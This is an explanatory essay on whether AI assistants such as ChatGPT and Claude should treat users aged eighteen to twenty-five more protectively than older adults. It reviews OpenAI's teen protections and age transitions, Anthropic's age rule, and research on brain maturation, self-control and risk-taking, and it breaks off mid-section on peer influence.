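# How protective should AI assistants be with users aged eighteen to twenty-five?

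## What happens today when a user turns eighteen?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, draft text and hold long conversations on almost any subject, including health, sex, drugs, money and grief. Some of what people ask for could hurt them, so developers have to decide how the assistants should respond. Age is one of the main facts they use, and in practice the only dividing line is the eighteenth birthday. Developers either add protections for users under eighteen or keep them out, and they apply the same rules to a student in the first week of university as to that student's grandparents. Young adults, defined here as people aged eighteen to twenty-five, have the full legal rights of adults while some of their capacities and circumstances are still changing.

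Suppose three people, aged seventeen, nineteen and forty, send ChatGPT the same message asking for a day-by-day plan for a five-day water-only fast to lose weight before a holiday. A fast like this can go badly at any age. Most people would probably want the assistant to take more care with the seventeen-year-old, and fewer would object if it gave the forty-year-old a plan with a note about who should not try it. The nineteen-year-old is harder to place, being only two years older than the seventeen-year-old but legally an adult like the forty-year-old.

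Taking more care here means some degree of paternalism, which is limiting or steering a person's choice for their own good without their agreement. An assistant asked for a fasting plan can refuse to write it, give general facts about fasting but leave out the schedule, warn the user and then help, or redirect the user toward a slower diet or a doctor. The company behind the assistant can also alert someone, such as a parent. A user who is refused knows it and can look elsewhere, but an omission may take away just as much while the answer still looks complete.

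Whether a protection is paternalistic depends on its motive and on whether the user agreed to it. Refusing to help build a bomb is not paternalism, because the refusal protects other people. A refusal meant only to protect the company from lawsuits is not paternalism either, although the user may be unable to tell the difference. An alert that the user set up in advance is not paternalistic because the user agreed to it.

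### OpenAI's two sets of rules

In 2024, OpenAI first published its model specification, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is partly a description of current behavior and partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do, and acknowledges that the models do not yet fully follow it. A rule in the Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants but weaker evidence of what users get. The Spec also covers only the models, while much of what changes at eighteen is in the surrounding product, which includes account settings, parental controls and alerts.

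The Spec contains hard rules, which hold whatever a user asks, and defaults, which the user can change. OpenAI puts its extra rules for teenagers, the Under-18 Principles, among the hard rules, so a seventeen-year-old is not supposed to be able to talk the assistant out of them. An adult faces fewer hard rules and has much more room to adjust the rest.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leans toward freedom for users in general. It commits the company to maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and lists minimizing harm as the next principle. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI says the assistant should provide the plan, and counts it as a violation if the assistant first presses the user to justify the venture ethically.

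In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the company internally describes its policy for adults as "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT does not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asks. It should not by default explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a short story in which a character does so. It should not flirt with teenagers or help them write such a story. If a user under eighteen has suicidal thoughts, Altman wrote, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities where harm is imminent. Altman ranked safety above privacy and freedom for teenagers. For adults, the policy was to extend freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom.

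The phrase "without causing harm" in that policy leaves open whether harm to the user counts. In some cases it clearly does. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm, and its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) makes no exception for adults when it describes this refusal. So ChatGPT is already a little paternalistic toward the forty-year-old. The dispute is over whether assistants should be somewhat more paternalistic toward young adults.

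OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles in December 2025 for users from thirteen to seventeen. They rest on four commitments:

- Put teen safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or handling them as adults.
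- Be transparent about what to expect.

OpenAI tells the model to take extra care when a teenager brings up suicide or self-harm, disordered eating or body image, drugs or dangerous activities, sexual or romantic roleplay, or explicit material. The same applies when a teenager asks it to keep quiet about something unsafe. In practice, that should mean the model sets firmer limits, offers safer alternatives and encourages the teenager to talk to someone offline, or to contact emergency services if the risk is imminent. According to CDO Magazine, the rules also steer the model away from first-person sexual or violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic. The five-day fast falls under body image and disordered eating, so at seventeen the user should get the careful answer.

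The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and its chief executive, Arthur Evans, urged developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users". He was referring to children and adolescents. His advice seems to call for protection that decreases gradually with age, with more at thirteen than at sixteen. OpenAI instead wrote an age tier, a set of default behaviours for everyone in an age range, so thirteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds get the same defaults.

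### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI put these protections into a separate version of ChatGPT. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age from thirteen to seventeen or if its system estimates that they are under eighteen (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The estimate, called age prediction, is a statistical guess based on account activity or conversation. Constantin (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026) described the rollout as reaching every user under eighteen whom OpenAI can detect, but the system makes mistakes and may miss some.

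OpenAI tightened the Under-18 rules for the launch. The earlier version blocked romantic and sexualized roleplay. Under the revised version, ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks and that they are talking to an AI. When a teenager seems to be taking shortcuts on an assignment, ChatGPT can suggest Study Mode, which uses guiding questions to work through a problem. Suggesting Study Mode is also paternalism by the definition above, but of a mild kind that schoolteachers practise routinely.

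Users who turn eighteen may lose less protection than the written rules describe. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found failures in five areas when it tested the product.

### The week before and the day itself

OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes the sequence of changes, which the company is still rolling out to eligible accounts. The sequence depends on OpenAI identifying the account holder as eighteen or older, and the company's information about their birthday may be wrong.

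ChatGPT notifies the account holder about a week ahead that teen protections will end, and sends a reminder on or just before the day. A parent who has linked an account through parental controls also gets a notice. The protections stay the same during that week.

When a ChatGPT user turns eighteen, OpenAI turns off the teen protections by default, opens the features and settings available to adults, and gives the user full control of them. It also ends the link with the parent's account and tells both of them. Until then, a linked parent could set quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and study hours, when new chats start in Study Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, the parent could also remove image generation and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. The parent received safety notifications when the system detected signs of serious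 distress. At eighteen, the schedules stop applying and the notifications end. Settings outside the teen protections stay the same.

ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting makes it more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme standards of beauty. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting is on for teenagers, who cannot switch it off themselves, though a linked parent may be able to. Families that use the controls may therefore have some room to loosen protections gradually before eighteen. For example, a parent could switch off this safeguard for a seventeen-year-old and leave the others in place. At eighteen, OpenAI switches the setting off automatically, and the user may switch it back on.

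OpenAI could instead have left the setting on and let the new adult turn it off. New adults would have had the same choices, but those who wanted the setting off would have had to act, and those who never opened the settings menu would have kept it on. The week's notice gives the user information and time to think, but it does not make the change any smaller.

OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a one-page comparison for parents, states that OpenAI does not currently show advertisements to teenagers on any plan, but that adults on the free plan or the Go subscription may see them. On the day a user with a free account turns eighteen, they therefore lose a set of protections and OpenAI can start showing them advertisements.

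Mistakes about age can go in either direction. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* warns that an updated age prediction can move an adult's account into the teenage version, even after a period in the adult one. The adult can return by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona, which checks an identity document or a face image. If OpenAI moves a teenager to the adult version too early, only the teenager, not a parent, can complete this check.

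### What a new adult can choose to keep

Adults who want more protection have three main options. They can turn "Reduce sensitive content" back on or set up parental controls again, which requires the account holder's consent even if the parent sends the invitation. Since May 2026, they can also name a Trusted Contact.

Trusted Contact grew out of the alerts to parents. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated systems then detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging a check-in.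 The user can remove the contact at any time.

This is hardly paternalism by the definition used here, because users agree to it while they are well, for use at a moment when they might not ask for help. It is the most developed example so far of a protection that adults of any age can have without anyone else deciding they need it. Its weakness is that it reaches only people who set it up, and many of those most in need probably will not have done so.

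Even together, the three options also offer less protection than the teenager had. OpenAI says that "Reduce sensitive content" does not restore all of the teen protections. In August 2026 it announced that it was adding alerts about eating disorders for parents of linked teenagers, but Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. If the person planning a five-day fast showed signs of an eating disorder in a conversation at seventeen, OpenAI could alert a linked parent. If they had the same conversation at nineteen, OpenAI would not alert their Trusted Contact unless the conversation also turned to self-harm.

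Some critics think the problem is the adult version. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argued on the day of the launch that by releasing the teenage version, OpenAI in effect admitted that it knows which features do harm, can switch them off, and leaves them on for adults because they make money. That motive is hard for outsiders to establish. Elgan also overlooks that a feature can harm one adult and be wanted by another, which is the reason for treating adults as the judges of their own interests. But part of the complaint still holds, because an adult who wants an assistant that never implies it has feelings cannot turn on the full set of teenage protections, and OpenAI could offer that option without overriding anyone's choice.

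OpenAI's comparison for parents has one column for teens and one for adults, with no category in between. For teenagers, the model adds "developmentally appropriate safeguards". For adults, it balances safety, helpfulness and autonomy, and the adult column makes no distinction between nineteen and forty. OpenAI justifies the teenage rules by developmental science, but development does not stop at eighteen, so the science cannot by itself explain why protection should go from full to optional in one day. The rule may still need a sharp cutoff for reasons of law, privacy or simplicity.

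### Anthropic's minimum age

Anthropic offers no teenage mode, so users do not switch modes at eighteen. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* requires everyone who creates or uses a Claude account to be at least eighteen. New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers. Anthropic uses that information, state by state, to block people the store identifies as minors. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age in the store's records, so the user has to ask Apple or Google to do it.

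According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected were under eighteen and deactivate their accounts. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with Persona on checks in which some users would submit a government identity document and a live selfie. Common Sense Media found that Claude's age checks within the conversation were inconsistent and that a user could get around them by starting a new chat. Minors can also use Claude legitimately through other companies' products. Anthropic asks organizations that offer such products to minors to add their own safeguards, including age verification.

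Of the three people who want to fast, the seventeen-year-old should have no Claude account and so should get no answer from Claude. The nineteen-year-old and the forty-year-old have access on the same terms. The change at eighteen is more abrupt than OpenAI's in one respect, because a ChatGPT user may have spent five years with a protected version of the product, whereas someone who has kept to Claude's age rule has never used Claude. It is less abrupt in another respect, because nobody loses a protection they had come to rely on.

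### The adult mode that has not arrived

OpenAI nearly added a further division among adults. The Independent reported that in October 2025 Altman announced ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. He presented this as part of treating adults like adults. The Model Spec at the time ruled out erotica except in contexts such as education, medicine or history. Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI is not "the elected moral police of the world".

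In January 2026, OpenAI told its council on well-being and AI about its plan for an erotic mode, and the council unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The council members warned that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. OpenAI's age prediction had at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under eighteen each week, that rate would let through about twelve million.

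Better age checks would reduce the worry about minors, which is that they will be mistaken for adults. The worry about dependence would remain even if every check worked perfectly, because it concerns the adults for whom OpenAI designed the feature. Acting on that worry means protecting adults from something they have asked for, and the argument as reported is not limited to young adults.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode. A spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that the decision followed resistance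 from staff, advisers and investors. The company now wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. As of September 2026 the project had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

If the feature had launched as Altman described it, ChatGPT would have had three groups of users: teenagers, presumed adults, and adults who had proved their age. Joining the third group would have required only proof of being an adult, so a nineteen-year-old with a passport would have qualified on the same terms as a forty-year-old.

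## Does the brain become adult at twenty-five?

According to a popular claim, the brain, or at least the part that restrains impulses, is unfinished until twenty-five. If that were true, OpenAI, which justifies its rules for teenagers by developmental science, would have a reason to keep some of those rules until users turn twenty-five. That would mean treating the nineteen-year-old who wants to fast for five days like a seventeen-year-old rather than a forty-year-old.

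Researchers have found no brain change specific to age twenty-five. They have good evidence that the brain keeps changing through the twenties and beyond, and weaker evidence that people aged eighteen to twenty-one have somewhat less self-control than people a few years older, mainly when they feel threatened. An assistant has to respond to what people decide and do, so the evidence about self-control matters more here than the brain scans.

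### Where the number came from

In the 1990s Jay Giedd, a psychiatrist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to track how the brains of children and teenagers change. MRI involves no ionizing radiation, so his team could scan the same healthy children repeatedly. They found that grey matter grows in volume until roughly the early teens and then shrinks until old age (Medical Xpress, 2008). A 2004 paper by Giedd's colleague Nitin Gogtay and others drew attention to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people use for planning and restraint. Cohen, Breiner and colleagues (2016), in *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?*, cite that paper as evidence that this region still changes markedly into the early twenties.

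Journalists attached the age of twenty-five to the finding. In *What Makes Teens Tick*, Wallis and Dell (2004) had told *Time* readers that structural changes in the brain might help explain teenage behavior. The next February, the *Washington Post* ran Williamson's (2005) *Teens’ Risk-taking All in Their Heads?*, which reported that the part of the brain that inhibits risky behavior isn't fully formed until twenty-five. Other papers reprinted the story. In HeraldNet's reprint, *Study shows teens’ brains ill-prepared for driving*, Giedd says the finding "threw us" because the team had expected the brain to mature by eighteen or earlier.

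Scans from that period could hardly have located an end point at twenty-five because, as Adrien points out in *End of the myth*, the data often stopped at around age twenty. Researchers who see a curve still moving at twenty can't tell when it levels off, or whether it does. BBC Science Focus' *Your brain isn't fully formed until you're 25* also attributes the limit to context rather than biology, and mentions the theory that people liked the sound of the number. In Giedd's own result, moreover, the quantity measured shrinks from the early teens to old age, so it has no plateau at twenty-five.

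### What the scans measure

Grey matter contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies and the connections between them. White matter consists of the long fibers that link distant regions. Many of these fibers are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. From childhood to adulthood, the grey layer on the brain's surface thins and the white matter grows.

Neuroscientists mostly regard thinning of the cortex as refinement. *Searching for Signatures of Brain Maturity* (Somerville, 2016) describes the usual interpretation, which is that the brain is pruning connections it seldom uses, adding myelin and linking distant regions more strongly. An MRI scanner can't detect individual connections, so researchers infer these changes from the overall shape and signal of the tissue. A thinner cortex at twenty than at fifteen is therefore not direct evidence of better judgment.

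Other kinds of scan measure other things. Diffusion imaging follows the movement of water along nerve fibers, and researchers use it to map the brain as a network. Resting-state scans measure which regions become active together while a person lies still. *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* uses a ratio of two MRI signals as a marker of myelin in the cortex. Each measure has its own timetable:

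| Measure | When it peaks or levels off | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the network into a dense core and a sparse edge | Peaks at about 20 | Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* |
| Connections between regions at rest | Levels off at about 22 | Somerville |
| Efficiency of the whole network | Peaks at about 29 | Mousley and colleagues |
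| Structure of several brain regions | Still changing at 30, the oldest age in the sample | Somerville |
| Myelin marker in the cortex | Levels off at about 37 | *Waves of Maturation and Senescence* |
| Volume, from 15 to 90 | Never levels off | Somerville |

Depending on the measure, the brain becomes adult at twenty, at thirty-seven or never. Under the strictest definition, in which a brain is mature only when every measure has stopped changing, Somerville put the answer somewhere between "the 30s" and "never". Judges who attend Somerville's talks often ask first when the brain is finished, according to The New York Times (2016), and Somerville admits to giving them an unsatisfying answer. Bethlehem and Seidlitz, two researchers who worked with about 125,000 scans, told IFLScience that the answer depends on where in the brain one looks and which property one measures.

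Mousley and colleagues recently looked for natural age boundaries in the brain using diffusion scans of 4,216 people from birth to ninety. They treated each brain as a network of ninety regions joined by fibers and calculated twelve properties of each network, such as how short the paths between regions are and how cleanly the regions divide into clusters. They then compressed the average pattern at each age into a path through a three-dimensional space and looked for ages at which the path turns. They repeated this 968 times with different settings, and the turns gathered around ages nine, thirty-two, sixty-six and eighty-three.

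Mousley and colleagues use "adolescence" to mean the period from nine to thirty-two, when the brain's network keeps developing in the same direction, mostly toward greater efficiency. The direction reverses in the early thirties. It would be a mistake to replace twenty-five with thirty-two as the age of adulthood on this basis, because the analysis did not test how anyone makes decisions. The phase also includes both ten-year-olds and thirty-year-olds, so being in it is very weak evidence about anyone's judgment.

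The method also has weaknesses. The main analysis compares people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, and the conclusions about adulthood apply to the United Kingdom and the United States. The turning points depend partly on how flexible a curve the researchers fit, although they stayed fairly stable across most checks. A 2026 review, *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan*, adds that long-range connections, which help make a network efficient, are uncertain in networks reconstructed from fiber tracking.

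A 2026 article reprinted by SciTechDaily argues from newer findings of this kind that development continues into the thirties and that twenty-five was never meant as a hard end point. This corrects the myth, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether nineteen-year-olds need more protection. If the brain is still developing at thirty-one, and people that age manage their own lives well, a developing brain is not enough to justify protecting someone.

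### Reward and restraint

The dual-systems model is the best-known attempt to connect brain development to behavior. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* explains that, in this model, the brain regions that drive reward-seeking become more active and mature earlier than the regions that control impulses. In the early teens, thrills and friends' approval become more tempting, while the ability to hold back is still growing slowly. Later the temptation weakens and impulse control catches up. A nineteen-year-old, on this account, has a smaller imbalance than a fifteen-year-old but may have a larger one than a thirty-year-old.

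The model is appealing mainly because it explains how the same teenager can reason well in an exam and act rashly in a car full of friends. If immaturity were a general lack of ability, it should affect the teenager's reasoning in the exam too.

Critics have challenged the assumption that differences in the brain cause differences in behavior. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Teen Brain* asks whether immature brains cause teenage turmoil or the turmoil shapes the brains. Experience changes the brain, so a thirty-year-old's scan may differ from a nineteen-year-old's partly because the older person has had eleven more years of work, relationships and mistakes. Scanning each person once can't show how much of the difference comes from experience and how much from biological maturation.

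Researchers also disagree about how slowly self-control develops. A later article by Paus, Keshavan and Giedd, *Why do many psychiatric disorders emerge during adolescence?*, states that many executive abilities are already fully developed when a child enters adolescence. Executive abilities, or executive functions, are the skills people use to pursue a goal, such as keeping information in mind, resisting an automatic response and planning ahead. If these skills mature early, slow growth in self-control can't by itself explain why teenagers take risks, and it would explain even less about twenty-three-year-olds.

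### Calm decisions

*A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of when executive function matures. It combined four American datasets with 10,766 participants aged eight to thirty-five and seventeen tasks, such as looking away from a light that suddenly appears. Two of the datasets followed people over time, and two compared people of different ages. The researchers fitted each curve to the data without assuming that ability rises in a straight line, then checked at which ages it was still rising.

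Performance improved quickly from ten to fifteen, more slowly from fifteen to eighteen, and reached adult levels between eighteen and twenty. On average, more than 95 percent of the improvement in accuracy and 99.7 percent of the improvement in speed came before eighteen. Between eighteen and twenty, accuracy still rose by about 0.023 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average). Over two years, that adds up to about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice in ordinary life.

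This is strong evidence against the idea that young adults generally lack the mental ability to plan or restrain themselves. But one dataset, which ended at age twenty-two, supplied 9,151 of the participants, so the flat part of the curve through the later twenties is based on far fewer people. Planning may also take longer to develop than other skills. *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions in late adolescence* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which planning and verbal fluency kept improving into early adulthood. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues did include planning puzzles, though, and most of the change with age on any one task tracked a general ability that the other tasks shared.

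The more important limit is that all the tasks were emotionally neutral. Beatriz Luna, the senior author, told Neuroscience News that other things that complement executive function, such as control over one's emotions, can change with age. Somerville similarly separates "baseline cognitive maturity", the ability to pursue a goal in neutral conditions, from "cognitive-emotional maturity", the ability to keep doing so when emotions compete. People could reach the two at quite different ages.

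*Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle et al., 2019) tested for such a gap beyond the usual Western samples, comparing more than 5,000 people aged ten to thirty in eleven countries. Cognitive capacity, which supports logical thinking, reached adult levels at about sixteen. Psychosocial maturity, which includes self-control and thinking about the future, reached adult levels only after eighteen. Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist who worked on the international research, told Inside Science that emotional maturity takes "at least until age 22 or so."

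The range of countries makes it less likely that the gap comes only from American upbringing. But Icenogle and colleagues compared different people at each age, so some of the difference could come from when people were born rather than their age. The two ages of maturity also don't show how far the average nineteen-year-old is from maturity. A shortfall that lasts until twenty-two could be large enough to justify different treatment or too small to matter.

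### Decisions under threat

Cohen and colleagues measured impulse control at the ages in dispute. Their final sample of 110 people consisted of 41 aged thirteen to seventeen, 35 aged eighteen to twenty-one, and 34 aged twenty-two to twenty-five. Participants lay in a scanner while faces appeared for half a second each. They had to press a button for one expression, such as calm, and hold back for another, such as fearful. Their score rose when they pressed for the right faces and fell when they failed to hold back.

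The background color signaled what might happen next. One color meant that a loud, unpleasant noise could come at any time, another that participants might win up to $100, and a third that nothing would happen. This let the researchers compare self-control under threat, under excitement and in a neutral state.

Under threat, the group aged eighteen to twenty-one scored 0.66 standard deviations below the group aged twenty-two to twenty-five. That is conventionally a medium-sized difference, and about half the 1.24 gap between the teenagers and the oldest group. The differences under excitement (0.49) and in the neutral state (0.38) were not statistically significant. When fearful faces appeared in the neutral state, the difference was 0.80, so a brief sign of danger seems to have had a similar effect to a lasting threat.

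The data fit the common summary that young adults are mature when calm and immature when upset, but they don't establish it. Cohen and colleagues analyzed each state separately and found a significant difference under threat but not in the neutral state. That doesn't show that the size of the difference depends on the state. With groups this small, a rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 for the threat result and from about −0.1 to 0.9 for the neutral one, so the true difference could be the same in both.

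The shape of the age trend is also uncertain. *The Role of Affective Control in Emotion Regulation During Adolescence* describes the experiment as showing steady improvement with age in the neutral state and a curved pattern in the two emotional states. In the original analysis, a curve explained 24 percent of the variation under threat and a straight line 23 percent. Under excitement, each explained 13 percent. If a straight line fits about as well, the experiment doesn't clearly show where improvement stops.

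The results also don't fit the dual-systems model neatly. The model is mainly about how strongly rewards attract people, but the clearest difference at eighteen to twenty-one came from the threat of a noise, not the chance of money. $100 may not have been exciting enough, or a larger sample might have shown a difference with money too.

For a rule about young adults, though, the experiment's biggest limitation is that its adult group was aged twenty-two to twenty-five, so all of them would be young adults by the definition used here. The experiment can't show that people of twenty-four differ from people of forty, because it included no one over twenty-five. If it supports any boundary after eighteen, it supports one at around twenty-one or twenty-two.

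Holding back a button press for half a second is also very different from asking an assistant for a fasting plan. Someone typing a message has time to think, and the plan takes five days to carry out. But people also open ChatGPT in the middle of the night after a breakup or a cruel remark about their weight. The research gives some reason to worry more about a nineteen-year-old in that state, but very little reason to worry about one calmly comparing diets in the afternoon.

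### From the average to one person

If the difference under threat is as large as Cohen and colleagues measured, the group aged eighteen to twenty-one scores on average 0.66 standard deviations below the older group. To see what this would mean for individuals, we can assume that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread.

The two curves overlap by about 74 percent. About a quarter of the younger group score above the older group's average. If you picked one person at random from each group, the younger one would have better self-control about 32 percent of the time. Someone guessing a person's group from their score alone would be right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. For the smaller difference in the neutral state, 0.38, the overlap rises to about 85 percent.

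Protective rules are usually aimed at people with unusually poor control. The lowest fifth of the older group score below −0.84, as do about 43 percent of the younger group. Members of the younger group are therefore more than twice as likely to score this low, a substantial difference that might well justify a protection that inconveniences users little. But a rule based on age would also cover the 57 percent of the younger group who score above −0.84.

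The same rule would miss most of the people it was meant for. Suppose an assistant has 100 users aged eighteen to twenty-one and 1,000 older users, and assume generously that people of every later age do as well as those aged twenty-two to twenty-five. Then 43 younger users and 200 older ones would fall below the line for low control. Extra protection for the younger group would reach fewer than one in five of those 243 people, because older adults, though individually less likely to need help, are much more numerous.

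Measurement noise, such as someone having a bad day in the scanner, spreads out the scores and makes the groups overlap more than their underlying abilities do. With a perfect test, the gap between the groups would look larger, but many nineteen-year-olds would still have better control than many people in their mid-twenties.

Brain scans have the same problem. Somerville describes research by Dosenbach and colleagues (2010), who trained a program to estimate the age of people between seven and thirty from the connections in their brains. The estimates accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in age. By this measure, some eight-year-olds had more mature brains than some twenty-five-year-olds, but presumably nobody would conclude that those eight-year-olds should have the legal rights of adults.

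### Does a brain difference add anything?

Cohen and colleagues also recorded brain activity during the task. Under threat, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in processing emotion, was more active in teenagers and in the group aged eighteen to twenty-one than in the oldest group. People with more activity there tended to do worse on the task. The correlation was −0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, and it was still −0.22 after the researchers took age into account. Activity in that region therefore explains about 5 percent of the differences in performance that age leaves unexplained.

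Activity in another region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which people use to control their attention and responses, predicted performance less well. Its correlation with performance when fearful faces appeared was 0.20, which fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, when age was taken into account. Younger people had less activity there and also did worse, but among people of the same age, the scan gave little information about who would do worse.

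Even with a much stronger correlation, the scan would add little, because the test of self-control already shows whether nineteen-year-olds control themselves less well than older adults. If they do just as well, it hardly matters for protection that their brains look different during the test. Brain images make the finding feel more solid, and Somerville warns that such evidence may be excessively persuasive to people who make law and policy.

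Scans could still be useful if they predicted something that behavioral tests miss, such as how people will act in situations too dangerous to stage in a laboratory. They might also help explain why a difference in behavior exists. For example, young adults could do worse under threat because the relevant circuits are still maturing, or because they have had less practice at carrying on while frightened. So far, scans haven't distinguished between these explanations, since practice also changes the brain.

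An assistant would have reason to treat the two cases differently. A clear explanation can give someone who hasn't learned how a long fast goes wrong much of what they need. Someone who knows the danger but can't hold back while upset probably needs time to calm down, and more information about electrolytes won't help them much.

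## Do young adults take more dangerous risks, and why?

Young adults are harmed more than older adults by some dangers, such as gambling, and much less by others, such as drug overdose. Where they are harmed more, the reason may be exposure to danger or inexperience rather than recklessness. A nineteen-year-old might crash a car because he likes driving fast (willingness to take risks), because he drives more at night (exposure), or because he has had a license for six months and misjudges a wet bend (inexperience). Accident statistics mix all three causes together.

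In a laboratory, researchers can at least hold exposure constant by offering everyone the same gamble.

### The same gamble at every age

*The Puzzle of Adolescent Risk Taking* (Defoe, 2016) reports a 2015 meta-analysis by Defoe and three colleagues. They statistically pooled the results of 28 experiments in which people of different ages made risky choices for points or money. In one task, players earn a point each time they pump up a balloon, but lose everything if it bursts. The researchers counted a choice as risky if it had the widest range of possible outcomes, whether or not it was a bad bet.

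Adolescents aged eleven to nineteen took no more risks than children (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations). Groups of adolescents with an average age of twelve took slightly more risks than those with an average age of sixteen, by 0.15 standard deviations. Adolescents took more risks than adults, according to *Heightened adolescent risk-taking?*, a later review of the same findings. Willingness to gamble therefore seems to be high in childhood and to fall from the mid-teens onward, whereas drug use and serious accidents rise steeply through the teens.

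Opportunity probably explains much of the mismatch. A ten-year-old who would take the gamble has no car, little money and usually an adult nearby. Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017), in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, point out that adults supervise adolescents, especially boys, less as they get older. Many people gain still more freedom when they leave home at eighteen. Defoe's results also show that adolescents took fewer risks than children when a task offered a guaranteed win as an alternative, which suggests that they are better at avoiding a risk when they have a safe option.

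The tasks also leave out some of the uncertainty that makes real risks dangerous. Many of them state the odds or let players learn them quickly, but someone offered an unfamiliar pill doesn't know the odds of harm. Romer and colleagues describe an experiment in which adolescents were more willing than adults to accept a gamble with unknown odds, although adults were so wary that they turned down good bets. People who take similar risks on a computer could therefore behave differently at a party. Rosenbaum, Venkatraman and colleagues (2021), in *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?*, likewise note that laboratory experiments don't consistently reproduce the higher risk-taking seen in adolescents outside the laboratory.

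The meta-analysis is limited as a basis for a rule about young adults in much the same way as Cohen and colleagues' experiment, because its "adults" averaged only 24.98 years old. One experiment had two adult groups, aged twenty-two to twenty-five and twenty-six to thirty, and Defoe used the younger one because it was closer to that average.

Studies that compare younger with older adults give mixed results. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites large Dutch and German surveys in which older people reported less willingness to take risks. It also cites a meta-analysis of laboratory tasks in which younger adults took more risks in a balloon task, but older adults took more in a card game and an investment task. The evidence about sensation seeking, the attraction to new and exciting experiences, is better. In an American survey of 1,800 young people that Romer and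 colleagues describe, it peaked at around nineteen in men and sixteen in women. A nineteen-year-old man may therefore be unusually keen on novelty, though this doesn't mean he can't resist it.

### Friends in the room

Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, tested 306 people in three age groups: adolescents of thirteen to sixteen, "youths" of eighteen to twenty-two, and adults of twenty-four and older. They randomly assigned people in each group to take part alone or with two others of the same age. Participants filled in two questionnaires about risk and played a driving game called Chicken. In the game, players can earn more points by keeping the car moving after a traffic light turns yellow, but they lose the points if a wall appears before the car stops.

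Risk-taking fell with age. Being in company rather than alone roughly doubled risk-taking in the game among the adolescents and raised it by about half among the youths, but made no difference to the adults. If these results held up, they would be good evidence that people aged eighteen to twenty-two differ from older adults, at least when they are with friends.

Later work has found a smaller and less consistent effect. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) pooled 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants. Being watched by peers increased adolescents' risk-taking by an average of only 0.16 standard deviations, and the effect was statistically significant only when the peers also expressed approval of risk. Results varied widely between experiments. In one, by Lorenz and Kray (2022), 184 people aged eight to eighteen took fewer risks with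 the balloon when they believed a peer was watching.

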